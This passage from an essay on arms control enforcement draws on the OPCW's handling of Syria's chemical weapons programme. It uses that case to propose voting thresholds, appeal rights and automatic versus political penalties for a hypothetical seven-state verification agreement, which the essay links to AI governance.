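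None of this made Bashar al-Assad's government comply. Syria began to cooperate only under the new authorities, after Assad fell in December 2024. The inspectors had information that more than 100 undeclared locations might have been involved in the chemical weapons programme, in addition to the 26 declared ones. By late May 2026 they had visited more than 20 locations and found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, according to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The inspectors had rightly distrusted Syria's declaration for 12 years, but they needed access to the sites to show how much it had left out.

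Some doubts remain even though the Syrian government appears to be cooperating. The same report mentions 75 undeclared cylinders that disappeared from a site in the Aleppo area, and a Syrian military investigation into the loss. The cause could be theft, carelessness or concealment, which raises the attribution problem again.

Under the 2021 decision, Syria would regain its rights once the OPCW's Director-General reported that Syria had completed all the required measures. In May 2026 the OPCW still counted 19 of 26 issues as unresolved and none of the measures as complete. In OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), the Conference had already created another route by letting the Council restore the rights after "taking into account any progress made", and declared that this set no precedent.

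Syria added previously undeclared facilities, munitions and storage sites to its declaration on 15 June 2026, and on 9 July the Council restored its rights by consensus. Qatar had proposed the decision, which had 66 co-sponsors according to the Qatari Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights*, 2026). Syria can therefore vote again while the old programme is still being verified and destroyed. On 26 November the Syrian state news agency reported that a first chemical missile had been destroyed under OPCW verification (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*, 2026).

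There is a reasonable case for restoring the rights early, because a new government can hardly settle every question about a programme that its predecessor hid, and it needs some reward for opening the sites. But the next state to face suspension now has reason to hope it can negotiate the conditions, whatever the Conference says about precedent. Syria's suspension also shows an advantage over expulsion. Its treaty duties remained in force throughout, so the new government inherited them and inspectors could return without a new agreement.

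### Who decides, and how the accused can appeal

At the OPCW, investigators established the facts, the Council set a deadline and the Conference voted on the penalty. The seven states could divide the work in a similar way, with an inspectorate reporting on the evidence and the members deciding what follows. Past treaties offer some support for this. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches?*, examined 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements. Institutional bodies ran only 21 per cent of the mechanisms but carried out nine of the 13 challenge verifications, which respond to a suspicion. The sample is small, however, and carrying out an inspection differs from judging its result.

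If the accused does not vote, six states decide. With up to two liars in the group, expulsion should require at least three votes, or two liars could expel an honest member by themselves. It should require no more than five, or a guilty member's accomplice could veto the expulsion.

| Votes needed | An innocent member is safe unless | A guilty member with one accomplice escapes if |
|---|---|---|
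| 3 | One honest state joins both liars | Three of the five honest states have doubts |
| 4 | Two honest states join both liars | Two have doubts |
| 5 | Three honest states join both liars | One has doubts |

Four votes seem about right for a suspension, which the states can reverse, and five for an expulsion.

The accused member needs to know exactly which report is in question and to have the raw data and the method that flagged it. The British hosts in the dismantlement exercise had good reason to want a part in testing the equipment, and C should have the same right if an inspector's detector is the main evidence against it. Most importantly, C should be able to demand a fresh measurement with a different instrument. In the earlier example, an independent second test would clear about 470 of the 495 wrongly flagged cases, but also about five of the 95 guilty ones. While the appeal is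 pending, the others can ignore the disputed report, which does little harm to an honest member.

Disclosing the method is risky because C can use what it learns to prepare a better lie. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) addresses a similar problem in testing ways to evade AI agreements. It suggests that a jointly trusted panel keep the sensitive methods secret and publish its conclusions with their range of uncertainty. Such a panel could also hear appeals. But C would have to trust the panel without seeing everything it saw, so C should have a say in choosing the panel's members.

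The states could avoid some of these arguments by making the consequences automatic. They would settle the penalties before anyone knew who would face them, and no state would have to accuse a powerful neighbour. Automatic rules are also fast. Daley notes that a system that detects a forbidden AI training run only after someone has copied the finished model provides information but no warning. Daley proposes that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and include graduated consequences, such as closer inspection.

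The case for political judgement is that evidence rarely settles how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a proposed nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Daley describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, not the work of technical experts. An automatic penalty would fix such a judgement in advance, and it might then apply in circumstances nobody foresaw. If it relied on a test like the one above, it would also punish five innocent members for every guilty one.

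Whether a response is automatic should depend on the strength of the evidence and the size of the penalty. The seven could automatically ignore an outlying report or send inspectors after a failed audit, since a mistake would do little lasting harm. They could also automatically suspend C's vote if two contradictory reports were signed with C's key, with a quick appeal if C says the key was stolen. Expulsion should always require a vote. An automatic rule lasts only as long as the members support it. The OPCW's 2021 decision tied the return of Syria's rights to a report that all the measures were complete, and the members replaced that condition when they no longer wanted to wait for the report.
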